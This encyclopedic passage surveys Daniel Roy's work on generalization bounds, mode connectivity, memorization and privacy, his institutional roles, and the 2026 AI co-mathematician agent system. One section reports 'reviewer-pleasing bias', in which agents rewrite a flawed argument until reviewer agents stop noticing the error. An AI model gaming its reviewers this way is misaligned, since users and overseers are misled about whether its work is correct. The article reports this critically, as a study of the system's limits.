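The bound applies to the randomized network, not the one SGD produced. The SGD weights lie well inside the region that Q covers, but Dziugaite and Roy noted that extending the guarantee to them may require additional structure. The bound is also several times the measured error, so the 10,000 test images give a better estimate of how well the network works. The result was valuable as an explanation because it showed that SGD had found a large region of good solutions, and that such a region is enough to guarantee some generalization. Why SGD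 finds these regions remained an open question, and the experiments covered only one simple task and one type of network.

Džiugaitė (2019), presenting joint work with Roy in the workshop talk *Studying generalization in deep learning via PAC-Bayes*, said that most PAC-Bayes bounds were still vacuous in practice, mainly because of large divergences. Part of the divergence may come only from the choice of weights used to represent the network. In many networks, doubling the weights entering a unit and halving those leaving it changes the divergence but none of the predictions. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025), which cites the 2017 paper, examines whether such rescalings can help.

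### Testing the explanations

A bound that is too high might still help explain generalization if it rises and falls with the true error. Yiding Jiang and colleagues had tested many proposed measures of generalization for this by averaging rank correlations over a range of experiments. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), by Dziugaite, Drouin, Roy and colleagues, argued that the averages hid cases where the measures failed.

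They compared pairs of settings that differed in only one of the following: the network's width, its depth, the learning rate, the number of training examples, or the dataset, which was either CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects) or SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They trained ten networks per setting from different random seeds, which gave 100 pairs of networks for each comparison. For each pair, they checked whether a measure correctly predicted which network would generalize better. They made 1.6 million checks on 24 measures and judged each measure by the comparison where it did worst.

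All 24 failed. For every measure there was at least one comparison in which it picked the wrong network every time.

Suppose a measure is right in 95 comparisons out of 100, and the five it gets wrong are the only ones in which a network grows from four layers to five. Its average error rate is only 5%, but it predicts the opposite of that change's actual effect, so any theory behind it is wrong about depth. Something close to this happened with one measure based on PAC-Bayes, which did well when the depth went from three layers to four and failed completely from four to five.

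Jiang and colleagues also had not filtered out noisy comparisons. Of 4,000 comparisons of width, only 328 showed a difference in generalization larger than random variation.

The worst-case standard is strict, so a measure can fail it and still be useful within a narrower range. Most of the measures correctly predicted the effect of adding training data, and those based on the size of the weights did best when the learning rate changed. But a measure can track the error without being related to its cause. Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier doesn't change its predictions, but it doubles a bound that depends on the size of the weights.

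In *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity*, Dziugaite and Roy (2025) studied the complexity of the data rather than of the network. Buzaglo and colleagues had shown in 2024 that a large network drawn at random from those that fit the training data will generalize, provided that a small "teacher" network predicts the data well. Dziugaite and Roy gave a short PAC-Bayes proof of this result. Drawing random networks until one fits is guess-and-check, the procedure behind QUERY. If a random network fits with probability p, the distribution of networks that fit has a divergence of ln(1/p) from the distribution they were drawn from. A small teacher keeps p from being too small, because a large random network then has a fair chance of matching its predictions, and that chance hardly depends on the large network's size.

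Dziugaite and Roy therefore proposed measuring the complexity of data by the size of the smallest teacher that predicts it to a given accuracy. Roughly, the argument works as follows. Suppose that getting within ε of the best possible error requires a teacher of size 1/ε³ nats. With n examples, the excess error is then about ε + 1/(ε³n), and the two terms balance when ε is n^(−1/4), so halving the excess error takes sixteen times as much data. Researchers have measured such power laws, called neural scaling laws, in real networks. If the measured error falls more slowly than a given complexity would allow, the data must be more complex than that. Dziugaite and Roy used this reasoning to obtain evidence for lower limits on the complexity of standard benchmarks. It isn't proof, because the argument is about guess-and-check, while real networks are trained with SGD. In their slides on the paper,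 they say that there is still no good way to model real data.

### Linear mode connectivity

The 2017 bound depended on a broad region of good weights around the SGD solution. Roy and Dziugaite also studied how training runs end up in such regions, with Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin of MIT. In Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, the experiment goes as follows:

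1. Train a network for k steps and make two copies.
2. Finish training both copies on the same data, but in different random orders and with different random alterations to the images.
3. Average the two sets of weights in varying proportions, from all of the first to all of the second, and measure the error of each mixture.

The barrier is the highest error along this line minus the average error of the two finished networks. If it is close to zero (they allowed up to two percentage points), the networks are linearly mode connected, which means that both lie in the same low-error region and the straight line between them stays inside it.

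When the copies split at the very start, only the smallest network passed the test. For the others, the error midway between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing, although both copies worked well. This rise in error disappeared if the copies split a little later. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, needed 2,000 of its 63,000 training steps (3%) before the split. ResNet-50, trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, needed about 20%. After that point, the order of the data no longer affected which region the network ended up in. Because copies that split later have less time to drift apart, Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks with a full-length run after each split, and got the same result.

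Frankle and colleagues used the two-copies test to explain why a pruning method worked for small networks but not for larger ones. The method came from Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a freshly initialized network contains a small subnetwork that could reach full accuracy if trained alone. To find it, one trains the whole network, deletes the smallest weights and resets the others to their initial values. A ResNet-20 cut to 17% of its weights this way ended up 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full network. Frankle and colleagues found that the pruned networks reached full accuracy only when they passed the test. Resetting the weights to their values from early in training instead made the larger networks pass and restored their accuracy.

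*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) credits Frankle and colleagues with coining the term "linear mode connectivity". Much of the later work concerns networks that start from different random weights. Reordering a network's hidden units does not change what it computes, so two networks may learn similar features but store them in different units. Averaging their weights would then mix unrelated units. One remedy is to reorder one network's units to match the other's before averaging.

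This matters for model merging, which combines several trained models into one by averaging their weights. *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) tested reordering on models that had no common starting point. The merged models were still significantly less accurate than those made from models with a common starting point. The signals inside them also varied less than in the originals, a sign that they had lost some of the distinctions the originals could make. Research has continued with *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), on how sensitive training is to its starting conditions, and *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), on linear mode connectivity in the attention layers that language models use.

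### What a model reveals about its training data

PAC-Bayes bounds a model's error by how far training moved it from a fixed starting point. A related approach measures how much the model reveals about its training examples. If it reveals little, it cannot have fitted their accidental features. Steinke and Zakynthinou introduced the standard measure, conditional mutual information (CMI), in 2020. Its definition starts with n pairs of examples. A coin flip for each pair decides which of the two goes into the training set, and the model is trained on that set. CMI is the amount of information the model gives about the coin flips to someone who can see all the pairs. It is at most one bit per pair, and it is zero if the model ignores its data.

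For losses between 0 and 1, the average gap between training error and true error is at most √(2 × CMI / n), with CMI in nats. With 10,000 examples and a CMI of 50 nats, the bound is 0.1. If the model reveals every coin flip, the bound is 1.18, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 1.

In *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024), Attias, Dziugaite, Roy and colleagues examined whether accurate learners can keep CMI low. The paper won a best paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They studied problems where the loss is a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of the model, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. In their main example, each data point is a list of d numbers, each equal to either 1/√d or −1/√d, and the model is a vector of length at most 1. The loss is lowest when the model points in the same direction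 as the population average.

About 1/ε² examples are enough to get within ε of the lowest possible loss, however large d is. Attias and colleagues proved that when d is large enough (at least of the order of n² log n), every learner with this accuracy has a CMI of at least a constant times 1/ε² on some data distribution. A learner that uses as few examples as possible must therefore reveal a fixed fraction of them. Roy and others had shown in 2023 that CMI bounds fail for gradient descent on such problems. The new theorem extended this result to every learner that uses close to the minimum number of examples. For these learners, the CMI bound stays constant while the actual error can be arbitrarily small. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount, the lower bound on CMI is a constant times 1/ε.

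A simple example shows how a model can reveal its training data. Suppose the model is the average of 100 random data points in a million dimensions, rescaled to length 1. Because each training point makes up a hundredth of the average, its inner product with the model is about 0.1. For a new point, the inner product is typically about 0.001, so anyone who has the model can tell training points from new ones.

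The proof shows that no accurate learner can avoid this. An accurate model must align with the population average, but the learner has no direct access to that average and can get the alignment only from its examples. A fingerprinting lemma, a result from privacy research, then implies that the model also aligns with individual training points. In high dimensions, fresh points have alignment scores close to zero, so an attacker can use a threshold to separate them from training points. Attias and colleagues constructed such an attacker, which identifies on the order of 1/ε² training examples while rarely mistaking a fresh point for one.

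Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, got around this result by randomly projecting a trained model onto far fewer dimensions, adding noise there and mapping it back to the original space. The CMI of this compressed model, plus a term for what the compression changes, gives a bound for the original model that shrinks as 1/√n on the problem where the older bound stays constant. No attacker can identify a fixed fraction of the compressed model's training examples without being about as likely to mistake new examples for training examples.

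This is consistent with the ICML theorem on memorization, which requires a model of bounded length. The compressed model's length grows without limit as n increases, and this length hides the examples. The main theorem of Sefidgaran and colleagues is also weaker than it sounds, because it matches the gap between training and true error, and a model that ignores its data has no gap. They extend the comparison to the true error in an appendix. Their work shows that CMI can still give good bounds when measured on a compressed model, but a learner that must return a model of bounded length still has to reveal its data.

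Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction*, dispute the word "memorization". In their warm-up example, the data are rows of random bits, and all that is published is whether the two bits in each successive pair are equal. Someone who already has a row can check whether it was in the data, but nobody can work out any single bit of a row from what is published. They argue that the attack of Attias and colleagues is likewise a test of membership, by an attacker who knows the data distribution. Under the same conditions, they construct a learner from which nobody can extract examples, using a definition of extraction that discounts what the attacker already knew. The theorem is unaffected, but it does not imply that accurate models store copies of their data. Membership can still be sensitive, for example if everyone in the training set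 has the same disease.

### Traceability and privacy

Differential privacy rules out even this kind of leak. It requires that changing any one training example barely changes the probabilities of the possible outputs, which usually raises the error. Some error levels are therefore too low for any private learner but attainable by others. In *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓₚ Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025), Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues, including Roy and Dziugaite, determined what happens at these error levels.

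On the hardest convex problems with ordinary Euclidean distance, ignoring constants and logarithms, no learner given n examples in d dimensions can get its excess error below 1/√n, and no private learner can get below √d/n when that is larger. For 10,000 examples in a million dimensions, these limits are 0.01 and 0.1. Above 0.1, there are learners that reveal no examples. Below it, there is almost no middle ground in which a learner gives up formal privacy but reveals only a little, because every learner with excess error α reveals on the order of 1/α² examples. That is about 2,500 at an error of 0.02 and a fixed fraction of all 10,000 at the limit of 0.01.

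Voitovych and colleagues proved similar results for other ways of measuring distance. For some of these, nobody knows the best error a private learner can achieve, and their theorem gives a new lower limit on it.

The dichotomy does not hold for learning in general, because some problems that cannot be learned privately can still be learned without revealing much of the data. One example is classifying numbers by whether they lie above or below an unknown cutoff. No differentially private learner can do this for every possible cutoff on the real line, but other learners can while revealing only a handful of examples. More generally, for classifiers with VC dimension v, an attacker can trace at most about v(log n)² of the n examples, which is a small fraction when n is large.

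### Prediction without a fixed source

All of these results assume that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. In 2020, Roy, Blair Bilodeau and Jeffrey Negrea relaxed this assumption for a forecaster who combines the advice of N experts round by round, letting the distribution change arbitrarily between rounds within an unknown set. The forecaster's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single expert. If the data are independent draws from one distribution with a clear best expert, the regret can stay bounded, but if an adversary chooses the data, it grows as √(T log N) over T rounds. Roy and his co-authors worked out the best achievable regret for such sets and showed that Hedge, the standard algorithm, has higher regret than this between these two extremes when its learning rates are fixed in advance. They also gave a method that achieves the best rate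 without knowing the set. For example, if only two of 1,000 experts can ever be the best, the long-run regret grows as √(T log 2) instead of √(T log 1,000), about a third as much.

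## The Vector Institute, Google DeepMind and public statements on AI

Bilodeau and Negrea were doctoral students in the group Roy built in Toronto, where he also belonged to the Vector Institute from its start. Vector, a nonprofit that opened in 2017, is one of Canada's three national AI institutes, along with Mila in Montreal and Amii in Edmonton. Under the federal Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, the research charity CIFAR appoints researchers at all three institutes as Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, with several years of funding.

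CIFAR lists Roy as a founding member of Vector and dates his chair to 2017, with a renewal in 2023. The Institute for Advanced Study's profile *Daniel M Roy* dates the chair to 2019, but CIFAR's date is more reliable because CIFAR makes the appointments.

Roy dates his appointment as Vector's Research Director to September 2023. Graham Taylor, an engineering professor at the University of Guelph, had been interim research director from August 2021 and permanent director from September 2022. In the Vector Institute's *Graham Taylor named Vector Research Director* (2022), Taylor describes the job as serving on the institute's senior leadership team as the representative of a community of more than 700 researchers. The University of Toronto promoted Roy to full professor in April 2024.

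In 2017 Roy also received an Ontario Early Researcher Award and a Google Faculty Research Award. The University of Toronto also lists a Discovery Accelerator Supplement from NSERC, Canada's science and engineering research council. Roy was a member of the School of Mathematics at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, with funding from the Charles Simonyi Endowment. The institute expected him to work on numerically tight generalization bounds and noted his interest in a foundation for statistics that does not assume the data are random.

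### Students and postdocs

Roy names about twenty former students and postdocs on his homepage. Most of those with doctorates now hold university posts. The table groups ten of them by the main subject of their work with him.

| Subject | Student or postdoc | Later posts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse networks | Victor Veitch, PhD | Columbia, then assistant professor at Chicago |
| Sparse networks | Zacharie Naulet, postdoc | Assistant professor at Paris-Sud |
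| Infinitesimals in statistics | Haosui Duanmu, PhD | Berkeley, then full professor at Harbin Institute of Technology |
| Infinitesimals in statistics | David Schrittesser, postdoc | Full professor at Harbin |
| Information and generalization | Mahdi Haghifam, PhD | Northeastern, then research assistant professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago |
| Generalization and online prediction | Jeffrey Negrea, PhD | Chicago, then assistant professor at Waterloo |
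| Online prediction | Blair Bilodeau, doctoral student | Voleon Group, an investment firm |
| Very deep, wide networks | Mufan Li, PhD | Princeton, then assistant professor at Waterloo |
| Training across many machines | Ali Ramezani-Kebrya, postdoc | EPFL in Lausanne, then associate professor at Oslo |
| Probabilistic programs and model merging | Ekansh Sharma, PhD | Google |

Veitch and Duanmu both won their department's thesis award, and Veitch also won the Statistical Society of Canada's Pierre Robillard Award. Haghifam co-wrote the ICML prize paper. Sasha Voitovych, first author of the 2025 paper on privacy and traceability, was an undergraduate in the group and went on to a doctorate at MIT.

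Li studied networks before training, when their weights are still random. The standard theory fixes the number of layers and lets each layer grow infinitely wide, which makes the outputs follow a Gaussian distribution. This approximation gets worse as networks get deeper. Each layer multiplies the size of the signal by a random factor, and in a layer of n units the logarithm of that factor has a variance of order 1/n. These variances add up across layers, so ten layers of 1,000 units give a total of order 0.01, which is small enough to ignore, but 1,000 such layers give a total of order 1.

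In 2021 Li, Mihai Nica and Roy studied networks whose depth and width grow together at a fixed ratio and whose layers add to the signal instead of replacing it. The logarithm of the signal's size is then a sum of many small random terms, so it is roughly Gaussian, and the size itself is "log-Gaussian". In 2022 they extended the approach to the similarity between two inputs after they pass through the layers. In 2023 Li, Roy and other researchers applied it to the transformer, the type of network behind language models.

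Ramezani-Kebrya worked on a more practical problem. When several machines train one network together, each calculates weight changes from its own share of the data and sends them to the others, and sending them can take longer than calculating them. The method he developed with Roy and others rounds each number to one of a few levels before sending it. The levels are closer together near zero because most of the numbers are small.

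### The move to Google DeepMind

Roy is on leave from Toronto while he works at Google DeepMind, and he is not taking new students or postdocs. The Vector Institute still lists him as a faculty member and Canada CIFAR AI Chair.

Roy is one of 18 co-authors on the May 2026 paper *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system of AI agents for mathematical research. He and six colleagues prepared the system for evaluation. He wrote the text with Daniel Zheng and Martin Wattenberg, with input from five others, and helped draw the diagrams. Other people designed and built the system, according to the paper's list of contributions.

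Researchers can already use AI to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof, but they have to move the results between tools themselves. The co-mathematician puts these jobs in one workspace, where agents share files and send each other messages. The agents run on Google's standard Gemini models without special training.

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the process with a version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. In this version the shape has to turn both left and right, and the user wants to prove an upper limit on its area.

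1. The user uploads a paper and describes the problem. A project coordinator agent asks what exactly the user wants to prove, then drafts a research question and a list of goals. Work starts once the user approves them.
2. The coordinator opens a workstream for each goal, with an agent in charge of it. One workstream looks for methods that gave earlier bounds. Another designs a computer search, proves that its result would be a valid bound, and writes the code.
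3. These agents pass specialised tasks to further agents, which search the literature, write programs or attempt proofs.
4. When the code is ready, a third workstream runs the search on many machines at once.

The user can send the coordinator new instructions at any point. If the search is too slow, the coordinator tells the user and asks for a better way to rule out cases. The system also records failed attempts so that neither the user nor the agents repeat them.

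Each workstream must produce a written report with margin notes that give the source of its claims. An agent can't mark code as finished until the code passes its tests and a reviewer agent accepts both the code and the tests' expected answers. Several reviewer agents then check the report's logic, references and calculations. The same reviewers read every revision, and all must approve the final version. If the agent in charge can't satisfy them, it refers the problem to the project coordinator, and the user sees a warning that the report may contain unresolved errors.

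### Lackenby's group theory problem

The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system to settle Problem 21.10 of the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open questions in group theory. The problem concerns presentations, which define a group by generators and the equations they satisfy. A presentation of a finite group is "just finite" if removing any one equation makes the group infinite.

For example, the equations a⁴ = 1 and a⁶ = 1 together imply a² = 1, so they define a group with two elements. Removing either equation leaves a finite group, with four or six elements, so this presentation is not "just finite". The single equation a² = 1 defines the same group, and this presentation is "just finite" because removing the equation leaves infinitely many distinct powers of a. The problem asks whether every finite group has at least one "just finite" presentation.

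Lackenby typed in the question, and the system opened one workstream to prove the statement and another to disprove it. It first returned a proof in which a reviewer agent had found a gap. Lackenby thought the proof contained a "really, really clever proof strategy", and when he read the reviewer's objection, he realised he knew how to fill the gap. The system used his correction to write a complete proof. He then generalised the result, added examples and sent the paper through a final review, which found two minor errors.

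The agents had reached the strategy indirectly. They first searched by computer for presentations that are not "just finite", found two, and worked out a general way to make more. They recognised that this did not answer the question, since a group has many presentations, and submitted a report with a sharper conjecture. One of the reviewers then spotted a method for proving the original statement.

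Lackenby's case is good evidence that the system can contribute to new mathematics, but weaker evidence of what a typical user would achieve. Lackenby said that the system works best for someone who knows the area, and he had advised the developers on its workflow and interface. Zheng and colleagues chose their cases from a small group of invited mathematicians and report that others found the system less useful. In another case, the system produced proofs of two conjectures for Gergely Bérczi, but mathematicians were still checking them when the paper came out.

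### Limits and benchmark scores

An agent that cannot repair an argument sometimes keeps rewriting it until the reviewers no longer notice the error. Zheng and colleagues call this "reviewer-pleasing bias" and describe it as relatively rare, but give no figure. People also find such errors hard to spot. In other cases the agents never agree, and the argument degenerates over successive rounds into invented reasoning. The system can run for many hours without supervision, but Zheng and colleagues judged the models of the time to be far worse than people at deciding what to do when a plan fails.

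They also reported a score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of 50 research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI with answers that a computer can check. Epoch ran the test without showing the developers the problems, and gave the system up to 48 hours for each. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems that were not already public, or 48%, the highest score anyone had recorded. No previously tested system had solved any of three of those 23 problems.

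Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind many of the agents, had scored 19% on its own. Zheng and colleagues attribute the improvement to parallel workstreams, compulsory review and better tools. But the co-mathematician could generate unlimited text, whereas Epoch's usual test sets a strict limit. Without a comparison using equal amounts of computing, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from how the agents were organised.

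The record did not last long. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 98% for its model GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra*. On 12 September the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that the model had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI system had yet solved. Epoch had once suggested that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. The 48% and 98% scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch revised the test in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the new version corrects 12 problems and drops 7, together more than a third of the original test. The gap between the scores is too wide for these changes to explain all of it.

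### Statements on AI in mathematics and peer review

The co-mathematician paper also takes positions on how mathematicians should use AI. These are joint positions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted parts of the text, so the wording is not necessarily Roy's. Neither the paper nor Roy's homepage contains a statement from him on existential risk from AI.

Zheng and colleagues warn that AI could overload peer review. A system can write a 20-page attempt at a proof in minutes, but an expert may need days to check it, and referees are volunteers. If people use these tools to generate papers without guiding them, they expect more "plausible but shallow, incremental, or subtly flawed papers". Polished typesetting makes this worse, because mathematicians tend to associate it with careful reasoning, and language models typeset flawlessly whether or not the argument is sound.

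One reply is that AI could referee papers too. Zheng and colleagues agree that automated reviewers are good at catching algebraic slips and missing citations, but doubt that these reviewers can judge whether a result is deep or important. Automated reviewers may also struggle with the more basic task of checking whether an argument is correct, since the group's own reviewer agents sometimes approved flawed arguments after enough revisions.

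Formal proof is a stronger reply. If an author writes a proof in a language that a computer can check line by line, rewording cannot get a false step past the checker. A referee would still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the author claims, but that is usually much less work than checking the whole proof. Zheng and colleagues accept that formal methods could help with correctness, but argue that mathematicians would still need to understand new results and absorb their consequences, which a computer check does not do for them. This is persuasive, but it changes the complaint from a shortage of time to find mistakes to a shortage of attention for correct papers.

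They also argue that further gains in solving predefined problems matter less than they used to, because the best systems already match or exceed experts at it. They think developers should by default judge AI for mathematics by what people achieve with it. Lackenby's proof supports this, since neither he nor the system had completed the argument alone. But no standard test of such collaboration exists yet, and a few successes chosen by the developers can't substitute for one. Zheng and colleagues also expect that a stronger automated prover would add "considerable power" to their own system, so they have not shown that problem-solving has stopped being a bottleneck.
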